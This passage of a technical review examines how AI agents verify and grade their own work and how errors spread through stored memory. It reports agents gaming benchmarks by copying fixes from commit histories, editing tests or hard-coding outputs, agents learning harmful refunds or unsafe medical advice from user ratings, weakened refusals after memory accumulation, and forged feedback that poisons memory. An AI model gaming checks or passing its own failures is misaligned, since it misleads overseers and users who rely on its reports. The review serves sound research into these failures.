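| Final solution right | 26.6% | 77.5% | 78.7% | 57.3% |

The agents checked something in 99.5% of the runs with a complete solution. On average, their checks passed about 90% of correct solutions and just under 39% of wrong ones. Because the agents' first complete solution was wrong two times in three, only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct. The same checks would be tolerable for an agent that is usually right, but if these agents stored every first solution that passed, almost half of the solutions in memory would be wrong.

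An agent's starting accuracy strongly affects how likely a solution that passes its checks is to be correct. Qwen3.5-9B's checks exposed an error in 69.8% of its wrong solutions, while GPT-5.5's did so in only 49.6% of its own. Yet GPT-5.5's passing solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as Qwen3.5-9B's, because far more of its solutions were right to begin with. The errors a strong model still makes may be harder to find.

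An exposed error was much better evidence than a pass, since 92.7% of the solutions with exposed errors were wrong. Reflexion's tests on MBPP showed the opposite, as most of the solutions that failed were correct. Starting accuracy also explains part of this difference. If the average terminal agent's checks had been run on solutions that were right 80% of the time, as GPT-4's were on MBPP, only about 61% of the exposed errors would have been real. When a developer switches to a better model, passes should therefore become more trustworthy and failures less so, even if the checks stay the same.

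The checks helped the agents finish their tasks. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last. A signal can therefore be useful during a task even if it is too weak to use for deciding what the agent should remember afterwards.

Several details of the method limit what we can conclude from these numbers. The numbers describe the first complete solution, while a memory usually stores the last, and Luo and colleagues do not report how reliable the agents' final verdicts were. Their definition of a pass is loose enough to include confirming that a file exists, as long as nothing else in the same round contradicts it. They also counted an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, even when the agent overlooked it at first, so the agents may have noticed fewer errors than the table implies. The three judges agreed with human-corrected labels between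 77% and 87% of the time, on a sample of 20 runs. All ten models also ran in the same software.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also pass a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of earlier changes. The copied code may be correct, but a memory writer would draw the lesson that the agent should look for the fix in the history, which is useless for a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

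Sometimes no shortcut appears in the agent's actions. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of the web framework Django. If the agent had stored a strategy after this success, it would have credited the strategy for what the model had memorised in training.

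Agents with access to the tests can pass them in cruder ways, such as editing a test or writing code that returns the expected value for the tested inputs and nothing useful for others. Running the original tests from a copy that the agent cannot change keeps its edits from affecting the result. Adding a few cases the agent has not seen will catch most hard-coded answers. Neither precaution catches a fix that the agent copied, so someone also has to search the episode for places where it read the solution.

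### User ratings

Ratings, like labels, come from outside the agent, but they measure whether one person was pleased. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what an agent learns from ratings. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. They then judged whether the response served the user and the organisation the agent worked for.

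None of the seven models gave an unsafe response without the histories, but an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe with them. A service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested, because refunds had coincided with high ratings. In a medical case, Gemini-2.5-Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. These results show that strong models readily follow a misleading pattern in the histories, but 71.8% does not estimate how often this happens in practice, because the histories were short and built to contain such a pattern.

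Shao and colleagues also let a service agent build its own history over 100 simulated customer conversations, and tested it with ten requests after every tenth conversation. Its behaviour was stable at first, then deteriorated abruptly at round 60. According to the logs, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it connected refunds with good ratings. Ten requests per test are too few to say much about the timing. The customer was pleased, so the rating may have been sincere, but it did not include the view of the company that paid for the refund.

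Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. This instruction makes the agent more cautious with its memories but does not correct the misleading rating. A company could do better by checking each highly rated action against its own policy before the agent learns from it. The check would identify a refund that broke the rules, however highly the customer rated it.

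### Harm that appears after the verdict

Some actions succeed at first but cause damage later. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive into a folder, and the agent could save the code it wrote as a tool. The second involved a security risk, such as an archive containing a file whose path leads out of the folder and into system files.

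Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as judge. In a little over half of these cases the saved tool was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool but skipped a check that the new situation called for. A state check after the first task would have passed the tool, because the files were in the right folder and the flaw only mattered once the input became hostile.

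Task outcomes can also fail to reveal changes in the agent itself. Shao and colleagues measured how often a coding agent called SE-Agent refused requests for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of them before it had any memory, and 54.4% after it had collected strategies from three rounds of SWE-bench tasks. The SWE-bench tests check whether the agent fixed a bug. There is no reason to expect them to detect a change in what it refuses, so finding the change required a separate test.

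### Signals that an outsider can forge

An agent receives most of its feedback as text, which other people can forge. A web page can display a success notice when nothing has happened, a bug report can include an invented test log, and a group of users can give high ratings to whatever behaviour benefits them. Such attacks make memory poisoning harder to distinguish from memory pollution, because an outsider who controls the feedback can get the agent to write the harmful entry itself. The entry then lists the agent as its author and a real task as its origin.

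In a related experiment on code from strangers, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, 371 samples in all, and asked agents to turn each project into a tool. The most cautious of six models refused 7.3% of the time. When explicitly instructed to assess the project's safety, that model refused 69.0% of the time, but it still did not refuse almost a third of the samples. A trial run gives little protection because such code may behave normally until a particular input triggers it.

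The agent's software can separate some signals from text that others control. It can record exit codes directly from programs it started on a machine outsiders cannot reach, and exclude logs pasted into messages. It can also require each rating to come from a real transaction and limit how much any one account contributes.

### When a signal may update memory automatically

| Signal | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | Common fault | Cheap cross-check |
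|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program runs without a crash or timeout | It finished | Something stopped it | Wrong answer, no error | Try an input with a known answer |
| Tests supplied with the task | The tested cases work | Code and test disagree | Test demands an unstated detail or misses part of the task | Compare the failed condition with the task description |
| Tests the agent wrote | The code fits the agent's reading of the task | Either the code or the test is wrong | Code and test share one misunderstanding | Check that the test fails on the old code |
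| Tool response | The service accepted the call | The call, the permission or the service failed | Outage stored as a rule; empty result stored as a fact | Repeat a call that is known to work |
| Confirmation message | The system received a request | The request may not have gone through | Wrong item, or action still pending | Read the record in a new session |
| Check of the final state | The listed conditions hold | At least one does not | Side effects and later harm | Compare what should not have changed |
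| User rating | One person was pleased | One person was displeased | Pleasing the user harms someone else | Compare the action with written policy |

A signal should update the memory without human review only if neither the agent nor an outsider can alter it. That rules out tests the agent can edit, success messages on web pages that outsiders control, and ratings from unverified accounts.

Somebody should also have measured the check's error rates on labelled episodes from the same kind of work. This doesn't have to take many episodes. If a check rejects all of 30 wrong episodes chosen at random, its false-pass rate is probably below 10%. Whether 10% is good enough depends on how often the agent is right. If the check also has a true-pass rate of 90%, about 5% of the entries it passes will be wrong for an agent that is right 68% of the time. That rises to about 19% for an agent that is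 right only 32% of the time, like the average terminal agent on its first complete solution.

Low average error rates are not enough if the checker fails on the same episodes that the agent misjudges. Asadolahi and colleagues define the agent's bias on an episode as its own grade minus the true value, and the checker's error as the checker's score minus the true value. A useful checker follows the true value closely, and its errors correlate as little as possible with the agent's bias. They call this the error-independence assumption. Tests that an agent derives from its own misreading of a task violate the assumption, however many it runs. A query to the shop's order database is more likely to satisfy it, because the records don't depend on how the agent understood the task, although the agent may still look up the wrong order.

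The agent should record only what the signal established. If it gets a 403 error on Monday, it can record "this account could not open the payroll folder on Monday". The error is not enough evidence for "the payroll folder is inaccessible", and even less for "avoid the file system". Similarly, a passed test is reason to keep the code for the cases the test covered, but the general strategy behind the code needs further successes on different tasks.

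Finally, any harm from a wrong entry should be visible by the time the signal arrives. A compiler error meets this condition within seconds. Harm takes longer to appear when the entry concerns a refund, a change to access rights or a tool that will later handle strangers' files, so such an entry should stay provisional until the relevant accounts, logs or security checks are available.

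## Agents and models as judges of their own work

Many episodes cannot be checked by running code or inspecting a database, such as those in which an agent answers a question about a nineteenth-century treaty, summarises a contract or advises a customer. Someone has to read the result and decide whether it is right. In an agent that learns unattended, a language model does this, often the same one that did the work.

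### Early tests of self-correction

By 2023, several methods seemed to show that a model could find and fix its own mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated such experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the experimenters stopped the model as soon as its answer was correct, while in the other the model itself had to decide whether to keep its answer.

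| Model and questions | First answer | Review, stopped by the label | Review without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The label helps because it stops the model from changing a correct answer. The common-sense questions have five options each, so after a wrong answer, random guessing among the remaining four would find the right one within two tries half the time. Guessing alone would have raised GPT-3.5's score to about 88%, so its 89.7% is weak evidence that the reviews were useful.

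When GPT-3.5 reviewed its mathematics answers without being told which were correct, it kept its first answer about three times in four. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct one wrong than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They suspect that the request for a review made the models more likely to give a different answer. With GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy fell under all three wordings of the request they tried, though sometimes by only one question in 200.

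These models are old, and the experiment tested revision rather than grading. The terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied in 2026 improved their solutions after checking them, but they could inspect a real environment while they worked. More recent experiments on grading without evidence from an environment still find large errors.

### How often models pass their own wrong answers

Asadolahi and colleagues had models answer factual questions and then grade each answer without seeing the correct one. The false-pass rate (ℓ), the share of its own wrong answers that a model passed, was 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 54% for GPT-5.4-mini and 41% for GPT-5.4. The rates can't be used to rank the models, because the procedure for establishing the correct answers differed between them.

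Self-grading was even more lenient on BIRD, a benchmark of 1,534 questions that an agent answers by writing database queries. The agent marked 76% of its wrong queries as correct, along with 90% of its right ones. A wrong query can be well formed and return a sensible-looking table that answers a slightly different question.

Asadolahi and colleagues compared ways of checking a model's self-grades, using 300 of Haiku's factual answers, 100 from each of three runs with different random seeds. Haiku had graded 144 of the answers as right, but only 15 of those were. The correlation between its grades and the truth was 0.22, which implies that only about 16 of the 300 answers were right, so the questions were evidently very hard for it.

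Haiku therefore passed about 45% of its wrong answers in this set, well above the 31% the paper reports for the same model. The 31% has a narrow uncertainty range (26% to 35%), which suggests that it comes from a larger set of answers, but the paper does not explain the difference. Haiku's grades were somewhat informative, since it passed nearly all of its few correct answers, but they reduced the share of wrong entries only from about 95% to 90%.

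### Getting a second opinion

Let U be the truth about an entry (1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong), r the agent's own grade and V the score from a checker. The agent's bias and the checker's error are

b = r − U and ν = V − U.

The variable b is 1 if the agent passes a wrong answer, and ν is 1 if the checker passes the same answer. Error independence means that ν and b are uncorrelated. Nearly all of Haiku's answers in this set were wrong, so the correlation mainly reflects how often the checker passed the same wrong answers as Haiku.

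V must also correlate strongly with U, because even a coin toss would meet the requirement of being largely unrelated to the agent's bias. Asadolahi and colleagues measured both correlations for each checker. They then used the checker's score to lower the grades of doubtful entries, and measured how much this changed the correlation between stored grades and truth.

| Checker | Correlation with truth (V, U) | Correlation with the agent's bias (ν, b) | Change in the memory |
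|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, asked again several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Haiku as an adversarial judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | +0.10 |
| Average of the three GPT judges | 0.20 | 0.33 | +0.05 |
| Best possible weighting of the three | 0.42 | 0.30 | – |
| Verifier that retrieves evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.59 |

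Asking Haiku the same question again gave a score that was almost unrelated to its bias, but also almost unrelated to the truth. (Agreement between repeated answers can also serve as an admission gate.) Judgments from the larger GPT models tracked the truth better than GPT-5.4-nano's, but their errors were also more like Haiku's.

Combining the judges helped little, because the errors of the two strongest had a correlation of 0.69, and averaging cancels only the mistakes that judges don't share. Even when the judges were weighted using the correct answers, which no deployed agent would have, the panel performed far worse than the verifier with evidence. When all three judges approved an answer, it was right only 21% of the time. That figure would be higher for a stronger agent, since only about 5% of all the answers were right.

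Only the last checker could look anything up, so the experiment compares judges that rely on what they learned in training with one that reads other sources. It does not show that a model from another vendor makes a poor checker, since GPT-5.4 with a search tool might have done as well. Models from different companies train on much of the same text, so if that text often confuses two treaties, several models may give the same wrong date.

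### Why a checker with the same bias cannot help

Suppose the memory system moves each stored grade part of the way towards the checker's score. With a step α between 0 and 1, the new grade is

r′ = r − α(r − V) = (1 − α)r + αV.

Subtracting U from both sides gives the bias that remains:

b′ = (1 − α)b + αν.

The checker's error can always be split into a part that rises and falls with the agent's bias and a remainder that does not:

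ν = βb + η, where β = Cov(ν, b) / Var(b) and Cov(η, b) = 0.

Here β is the average amount by which the checker's error rises when the agent's bias rises by one. Substituting for ν gives b′ = (1 − α(1 − β))b + αη. The two terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

Var(b′) = (1 − α(1 − β))² Var(b) + α² Var(η).

The variance of b matters because it measures how unevenly the agent overrates its entries. If the agent overrated them all by the same amount, their ranking would still be correct.

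When β = 1, the first term equals Var(b) for any step, so the correction removes no error and adds the checker's noise, α² Var(η). This happens because if ν = b + η, then V = r + η, which means the checker is repeating the agent's grade with some noise. When β is above 1, any step increases the error.

For smaller β, the best step removes

(1 − β)² Var(b)² / ((1 − β)² Var(b) + Var(η)),

provided that this step is no larger than 1. Take Var(b) = 1 and Var(η) = 0.5. An independent checker (β = 0) can remove 67% of the variance. At β = 0.5 it can remove 33%, at β = 0.8 only 7%, and at β = 1 nothing.

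Asadolahi and colleagues' algebra shows that any checker with β below 1 can reduce the variance if the step is small enough. Partly shared errors therefore make a checker less useful, but they don't prevent it from helping. The paper describes error independence as a necessary condition for correcting the grades, which is a stronger claim than the algebra supports. The GPT judges' correlations of about 0.3 are not values of β and don't rule out correction. In the experiment, GPT-5.4 did produce a small improvement.

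Lower variance does not guarantee a better memory either. In a set where about 95% of the answers are wrong, a checker that rejected everything would remove about 80% of the variance without identifying the few correct answers. The checker's verdicts therefore also have to depend on whether each answer is correct.

Asadolahi and colleagues also give a condition under which the checker's errors should be nearly independent of the agent's. Apart from whether the answer is right, nothing must link the checker's evidence to how the agent reached that answer. An official register of treaties would probably qualify, but a web page that repeats a popular mistake would not, because the model may have learned the mistake from similar pages.

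### Did retrieval have easy access to the answers?

The verifier with evidence may have had an unusually easy task. It flagged 123 of the 129 wrong answers that Haiku had passed and none of the 15 right ones, which is close to how a checker with the answer key would perform.

Asadolahi and colleagues do not say how the verifier found its evidence or where the 300 questions came from. For a smaller experiment with 50 entries, they name SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions from OpenAI. SimpleQA's question writers had to support each answer with a web page, and they mostly kept questions that earlier models got wrong. If the 300 questions came from the same collection, Haiku's low accuracy would be unsurprising, and a web search could often find a page that states the answer.

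The paper answers the objection that the verifier was close to an answer key by pointing to BIRD, where it used a less perfect signal based on how a database query behaves when it runs. About 90% of the entries this signal flagged were wrong. But Asadolahi and colleagues infer from the signal's design that it is independent of the agent's bias, and do not report a measured correlation between the two.

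It is therefore reasonable to hope for a correlation of 0.76 on questions with published answers, but not on a contract summary or a judgement about which strategy was best. Frisk and Hansson's search agent was probably limited in a similar way on the capture-the-flag tasks.

### Larger panels of judges

A panel of three models from one vendor is a weak test of voting. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

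Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer without labels doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel can still be the safer choice. Kohli also chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

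*SynthAVE* (2026) reports a better result for voting, in a system that labels products for online shops. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding one that differs only in its prompt.

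Discussion between judges does not clearly improve on voting. In 2023 experiments by Huang and colleagues, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated school mathematics problems for two rounds and answered 83.0% correctly. Choosing the most common of nine separate answers gave 88.2% accuracy with the same number of responses.

### Judges that see the screen

An agent that uses websites or desktop programs leaves a record of screenshots and actions. Its judge therefore has more evidence than a judge of factual answers, but the record is hard to read well. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that two widely used judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, passed at least 45% and at least 22% of failed episodes, respectively. They also cite AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 episodes labelled by experts, on which no model judge exceeded 70% precision,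 meaning that at least 30% of the episodes each judge called successful were failures.

*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) studied judges from more than 13 model families in web browsing, computer use and robotics, and found a similar tendency to approve what the agent did, which it calls agreement bias. Extra computation during judging did not remove the bias. Asking the judge to state its expectations before assessing the attempt improved failure detection by 25 percentage points.

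Rosset and colleagues developed a related solution, a verifier that writes its criteria from the task alone. They separated this step from scoring because a model that does both at once tends to fit the criteria to whatever the agent did. The verifier then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and scores the attempt with and without them, which exposes claims that the screenshots don't support. It also searches separately for side effects, such as an unrequested item in the shopping cart.

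This verifier passed between 1% and 8% of failed episodes. Rosset and colleagues credit the combination of design choices. The model may also have contributed, since their verifier used GPT-5.2, while they list o4-mini for WebJudge and GPT-4o for WebVoyager's judge.

The verifier also scores the agent's conduct separately from the outcome. If a login page stops an agent after it finds the right product, the agent has failed the task, but its earlier steps were sound. A memory writer that receives both scores should be less likely to write a warning against those steps.

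Some evidence of whether an agent succeeded appears only on earlier screens, or on no screen at all. In one case from *VeriCUA* (2026), a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two judges passed the attempt, but a verifier that read the device's media store found the extra recordings. In another case, the agent put items in a playback queue in the right order, but only the app's database could confirm this, and both judges wrongly failed the attempt. In a third, the agent chose a park although a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one, and two of three judges missed the mistake. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't measure how often judges fail.

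### ReasoningBank's gains from self-judged episodes

ReasoningBank is the best evidence that self-judged memory can do more good than harm, even with judges this fallible. Ouyang and colleagues used the same model as agent, judge and memory writer. Across WebArena, memory raised the success rate by 8.3 points with Gemini-2.5-flash, 7.2 with Gemini-2.5-pro and 4.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues, Gemini-2.5-flash solved 23 more with memory and Gemini-2.5-pro solved 17 more.

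According to Google's announcement of the method, Ouyang and colleagues found it "quite robust against judgment noise". That claim is based on tests with simulated judges, but perfect labels still gave the best result.

The simulated judge's mistakes were random, so they were unrelated to the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a shop lists its cheapest products first, and fails ten tasks as a result. A simulated judge with 70% accuracy would mark about seven of the ten as failures, so the memory would receive more warnings than endorsements. A real judge with the same false belief might pass all ten and still be right 70% of the time across all tasks. The simulation shows that the method tolerates random mistakes, but did not test mistakes that the agent and judge share.

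However, the main results came from a real judge, not the simulation, and that judge's errors may well have overlapped with the agent's. Self-judged memory can therefore work on web tasks even though the judge makes mistakes.

The setting probably helped, because the judge saw the final state of the web page as well as the agent's actions and answer. Its instructions also named specific mistakes, such as listing a shop's top search terms without first sorting them by searches. And a lesson such as "check the filters before answering" may be useful even when the verdict on the episode is wrong. Nobody has measured how much each of these contributed. Ye and colleagues found a much smaller gain from ReasoningBank, 1.5 points with true rewards, which suggests that the results also depend heavily on factors other than the judge.

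### When looking right is close enough

Asadolahi and colleagues consider their results compatible with ReasoningBank's. In their view, self-grading helps when what looks right to the agent matches what is correct, and becomes risky when the two differ. How closely they must match depends on how often the agent succeeds.

Suppose a developer wants at most 10% of the stored successes to be wrong, and the judge passes 90% of right episodes. The formula for the wrong share then requires a false-pass rate of ℓ ≤ 0.1(1 − e)/e, where e is the agent's error rate.

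| Episodes the agent gets right | Highest acceptable ℓ |
|---|---|
| 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 68% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 32% | 5% |

By this standard, self-grading that passes 31% to 54% of wrong answers, the rates measured on factual questions, would be good enough only for agents that are already right about 76% to 84% of the time. A judge that passes 8% of failures would be good enough for an agent that is right 44% of the time. These are rough guides, and a memory that meets the limit at first can still get worse as the agent reuses its wrong entries.

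Whether a model can catch a mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. It can redo a sum, compare a booking page with the requested date, or see that a required section is missing from a report, but it cannot tell from the record alone whether a remembered date is right or whether a file exists on a machine it has not inspected. If a careful person who didn't already know the answer would need to look something up to judge the episode, the model judging it needs access to the same source.

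To measure how often an agent and its judge make the same errors, developers can take a small set of labelled episodes, select the failures that the agent marked as successes, and count how many the judge rejects. Suppose an agent fails 100 tasks, recognises 60 of the failures and marks the other 40 as successes. A judge that rejects 70 of the 100 has a false-pass rate of 30%. But if those 70 include all 60 that the agent recognised, the judge has caught only 10 of the 40 that would otherwise enter the memory as successes.

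## How stored mistakes spread through reuse

When a judge passes a failed episode, the agent stores it as an example to follow. The damage depends on how often the agent retrieves the example in later tasks and how closely it follows it. If the agent repeats the mistake and the judge passes it again, its memory holds two wrong examples.

### Agents repeat what they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents on long sequences of tasks, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identifies the type of attack in network traffic. For each new task, the software retrieves one to four similar past tasks and shows the model what the agent did in them.

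The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which Xiong and colleagues call experience-following. Suppose the hospital agent once wrote code to count the patients admitted in March, but the code counted admissions, so a patient admitted twice was counted twice. When someone asks about April, the software retrieves the March code, and the agent is likely to change the month and keep the error.

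Similar tasks often have similar answers, so similar outputs don't prove that the agent copied. The similarity scores were also running averages, which can rise together just because the store is growing. Xiong and colleagues got better evidence by rerunning the driving agent with the same retrieved examples for each task, but with the agent's own past path in each example replaced by the correct one.

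The agent did better with the corrected examples almost from the start. The gap kept growing both when the agent stored every attempt and when a language model chose what to store. When the agent stored only paths close to the correct one, the gap shrank, and after about 2,000 tasks it did better with its own examples than with the corrected ones. This surprised Xiong and colleagues, who did not establish the reason. Perhaps a model can more easily imitate a path it could have planned itself.

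Stored mistakes leading to new ones would explain the growing disadvantage, but so might a change in what the agent retrieved. The store began with 180 correct examples, and as it filled up, the agent probably retrieved its own attempts more often. Bad examples do harm even when the agent's attempts are not stored. In a separate test, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the starting examples and let the agent store nothing new, and its performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks.

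Written reflections can mislead an agent in the same way. *Honest Lying* (2026) describes Reflexion agents that write a confident but false account of a task, retrieve it on the next attempt and reinforce it in their next reflection. In some environments, the agents could solve tasks without reflections but did worse with them.

### Choosing what to store and what to delete

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding entries. The strictest simulates a careful human reviewer by comparing each attempt with the correct answer.

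| What the agent adds to its starting examples | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything made two of the agents worse than storing nothing. The strict rule worked best for all three, although its three-point lead on network attacks could be chance because there were only 1,200 tasks.

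The size of the stores indicates roughly how many errors the model's approval let through. The hospital agent answered about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly but added 1,781 attempts to its store, so at least 58% of the additions were wrong. Its accuracy still nearly doubled. Approval here meant only that the agent had signaled it was finished, so the filter mainly removed attempts that never reached an answer. Code that gives a wrong answer can still show which tables exist and how to query them, which may be why the store helped despite its many errors.

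The driving agent did worse with model-approved attempts than with its starting examples alone, although the minimum share of wrong entries among its additions was much lower, at about 24%. A wrong driving path probably contains little else worth learning. How many wrong entries an agent can tolerate therefore depends partly on what else it can learn from them.

One deletion rule removes entries that the agent has rarely retrieved during the last 200 or 300 tasks. It shrank the memory stores by 60% to 85% and never lowered performance by more than two points, so most entries contributed very little.

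Another rule removes an entry if the agent has retrieved it at least five times and the tasks that used it went badly on average. The result depended on who decided how those tasks went:

| Judge used for adding and deleting | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Model, with deletion by results | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |
| Correct answers, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
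| Correct answers, with deletion by results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

When correct answers were available, the rule improved all three agents. It mainly removed entries that looked relevant to a new task but whose output the agent did not follow closely. Applying both deletion rules reduced the hospital agent's store from 1,012 entries to 248, and the agent's accuracy was 42.9%.

When the model judged whether later tasks had succeeded, deleting memory entries based on those judgments lowered the score on network attacks by more than seven points. As with ACE's counters, a wrong judgment can credit an entry that misled the agent, but here it can also cause a good entry to be deleted. Cleaning up a memory this way therefore requires a signal that accurately shows whether later tasks succeeded.

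### How inflated grades increase a wrong entry's influence

Xiong and colleagues' agents retrieved entries by similarity. Some memory systems also grade each entry, and Asadolahi and colleagues analysed what happens when wrong entries get good grades. They define an entry's influence as the probability that the agent retrieves it multiplied by how much the agent then trusts it. An inflated grade can raise either factor.

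If the software retrieves entries with higher grades more often, inflated grades affect retrieval. A common method is a softmax, which retrieves each entry with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the entry's grade and T is a temperature. Lowering T makes retrieval favor high grades more strongly.

Take a store with 20 wrong and 80 right entries and a temperature of 0.5. With honest grades, the wrong entries have a grade of 0 and a weight of 1, while the right ones have a grade of 1 and a weight of exp(2), or about 7.39. The wrong entries' share of retrieval is

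20 / (20 + 80 × 7.39) ≈ 3.3%.

If the judge also gives every wrong entry a grade of 1, all the weights are equal and the share rises to 20/100, or 20%, so the agent retrieves wrong entries about six times as often. If the judge inflates the wrong grades only halfway, to 0.5, the share is about 8.4%.

The wrong entries also make up 20% of the store, so full inflation cancels the benefit of grading but doesn't make retrieval worse than picking entries at random. Retrieval would be worse than random only if the judge graded wrong entries higher than right ones. Inflation makes a bigger difference at lower temperatures. At T = 0.1, accurate grades would almost eliminate wrong entries from retrieval, but full inflation would still bring them back to 20%.

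When the software retrieves entries by similarity alone, grades don't affect which ones it finds, but an agent that sees the grades may still trust some entries more than others. Suppose an agent follows 60% of the retrieved entries marked as successes and 15% of those marked as failures. Marking a wrong entry as a success instead of a failure then makes the agent four times as likely to follow it, even though the entry is retrieved no more often. If the grades affect both retrieval and trust, the two increases multiply.

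Putting memory in a less prominent place probably won't reduce this trust. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) tested agents whose memories conflicted with their task. The damage was about the same whether the memory text was in the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, or below each page the agent viewed. The harm occurred only in tasks of some length, so it came from following the memory over several steps rather than from a single wrong click.

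Deleting a wrong rule from an agent's memory does not remove everything the rule influenced. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the memory may still contain episodes in which the agent followed the rule, and that the agent can infer the rule from them again.

### How far feedback can raise the wrong share

The formula for the wrong share of stored successes assumed that the agent always fails 32% of its tasks. Asadolahi and colleagues let the error rate rise as the memory gets worse:

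e = e0 + κp.

Here p is the fraction of trusted entries (those marked as successes) that are wrong. The agent's error rate with a clean memory is e0, and κ is the increase in that rate as p goes from 0 to 1. The model caps the error rate e at 1.

The earlier formula then gives the wrong share of the new entries that pass:

q(p) = eℓ / (eℓ + (1 − e)s).

If q is higher than p, the new entries are worse than the existing ones and the store deteriorates. If q is lower, the store improves. It settles where q(p) = p. Substituting e0 + κp for e and multiplying out gives

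κ(ℓ − s)p² + (e0(ℓ − s) + s − κℓ)p − e0ℓ = 0.

Asadolahi and colleagues estimated the four values from an agent working on BIRD, the benchmark of database questions: e0 = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. These are the values of the lenient signal in the earlier example, with feedback added. The equation becomes

−0.0532p² + 0.5664p − 0.2432 = 0,

and its only solution between 0 and 1 is p ≈ 0.45, compared with 0.28 without feedback.

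If an agent starts with a clean memory and replaces its whole store after every 100 tasks, 28% of the entries it first stores as successes are wrong. Reading that store raises the agent's error rate to 43%, so 39% of the next store is wrong. The share rises to 43% and 44% in the following two stores and levels off near 45%. At that point the agent fails about 49 tasks in 100, and the judge passes 37 of these failures and 46 of the 51 successes. A store that keeps its old entries would approach the same level more slowly.

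The strength of this feedback depends heavily on the judge. With the strict signal from the earlier example (ℓ = 0.10), the same dependence on memory raises the wrong share only from 5.0% to 5.4%. The agent still makes more mistakes when it reads wrong entries, but few of those mistakes get back into the store.

### Can the whole store become wrong?

A steady state is stable if the store returns to it after a small disturbance. In this model, that requires

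κℓs / (e*(ℓ − s) + s)² < 1,

where e* is the error rate at the steady state. For the BIRD values, e* is 0.49 and the left side is about 0.38. If something pushed the wrong share 10 points too high, the next replacement store would be only about 4 points too high.

Asadolahi and colleagues argue that when κ is large enough, the steady state becomes unstable and the store drifts towards p = 1, where every entry is wrong. Their proof assumes that an agent with only wrong entries fails every task. In the model, this is true only if e0 + κ is at least 1, but on BIRD the sum is 0.70. Even with only wrong entries, the agent would get 30% of its tasks right, and about 66% of the next entries it stored as successes would be wrong, so the share of wrong entries would fall towards 45%.

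The same reasoning applies to other values. As long as e0 + κ is below 1 and the judge passes some right and some wrong episodes, the equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1, and it is stable. With the lenient judge and e0 = 0.32, the steady state changes with κ as follows:

| κ, dependence on memory | Wrong share of trusted entries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28% |
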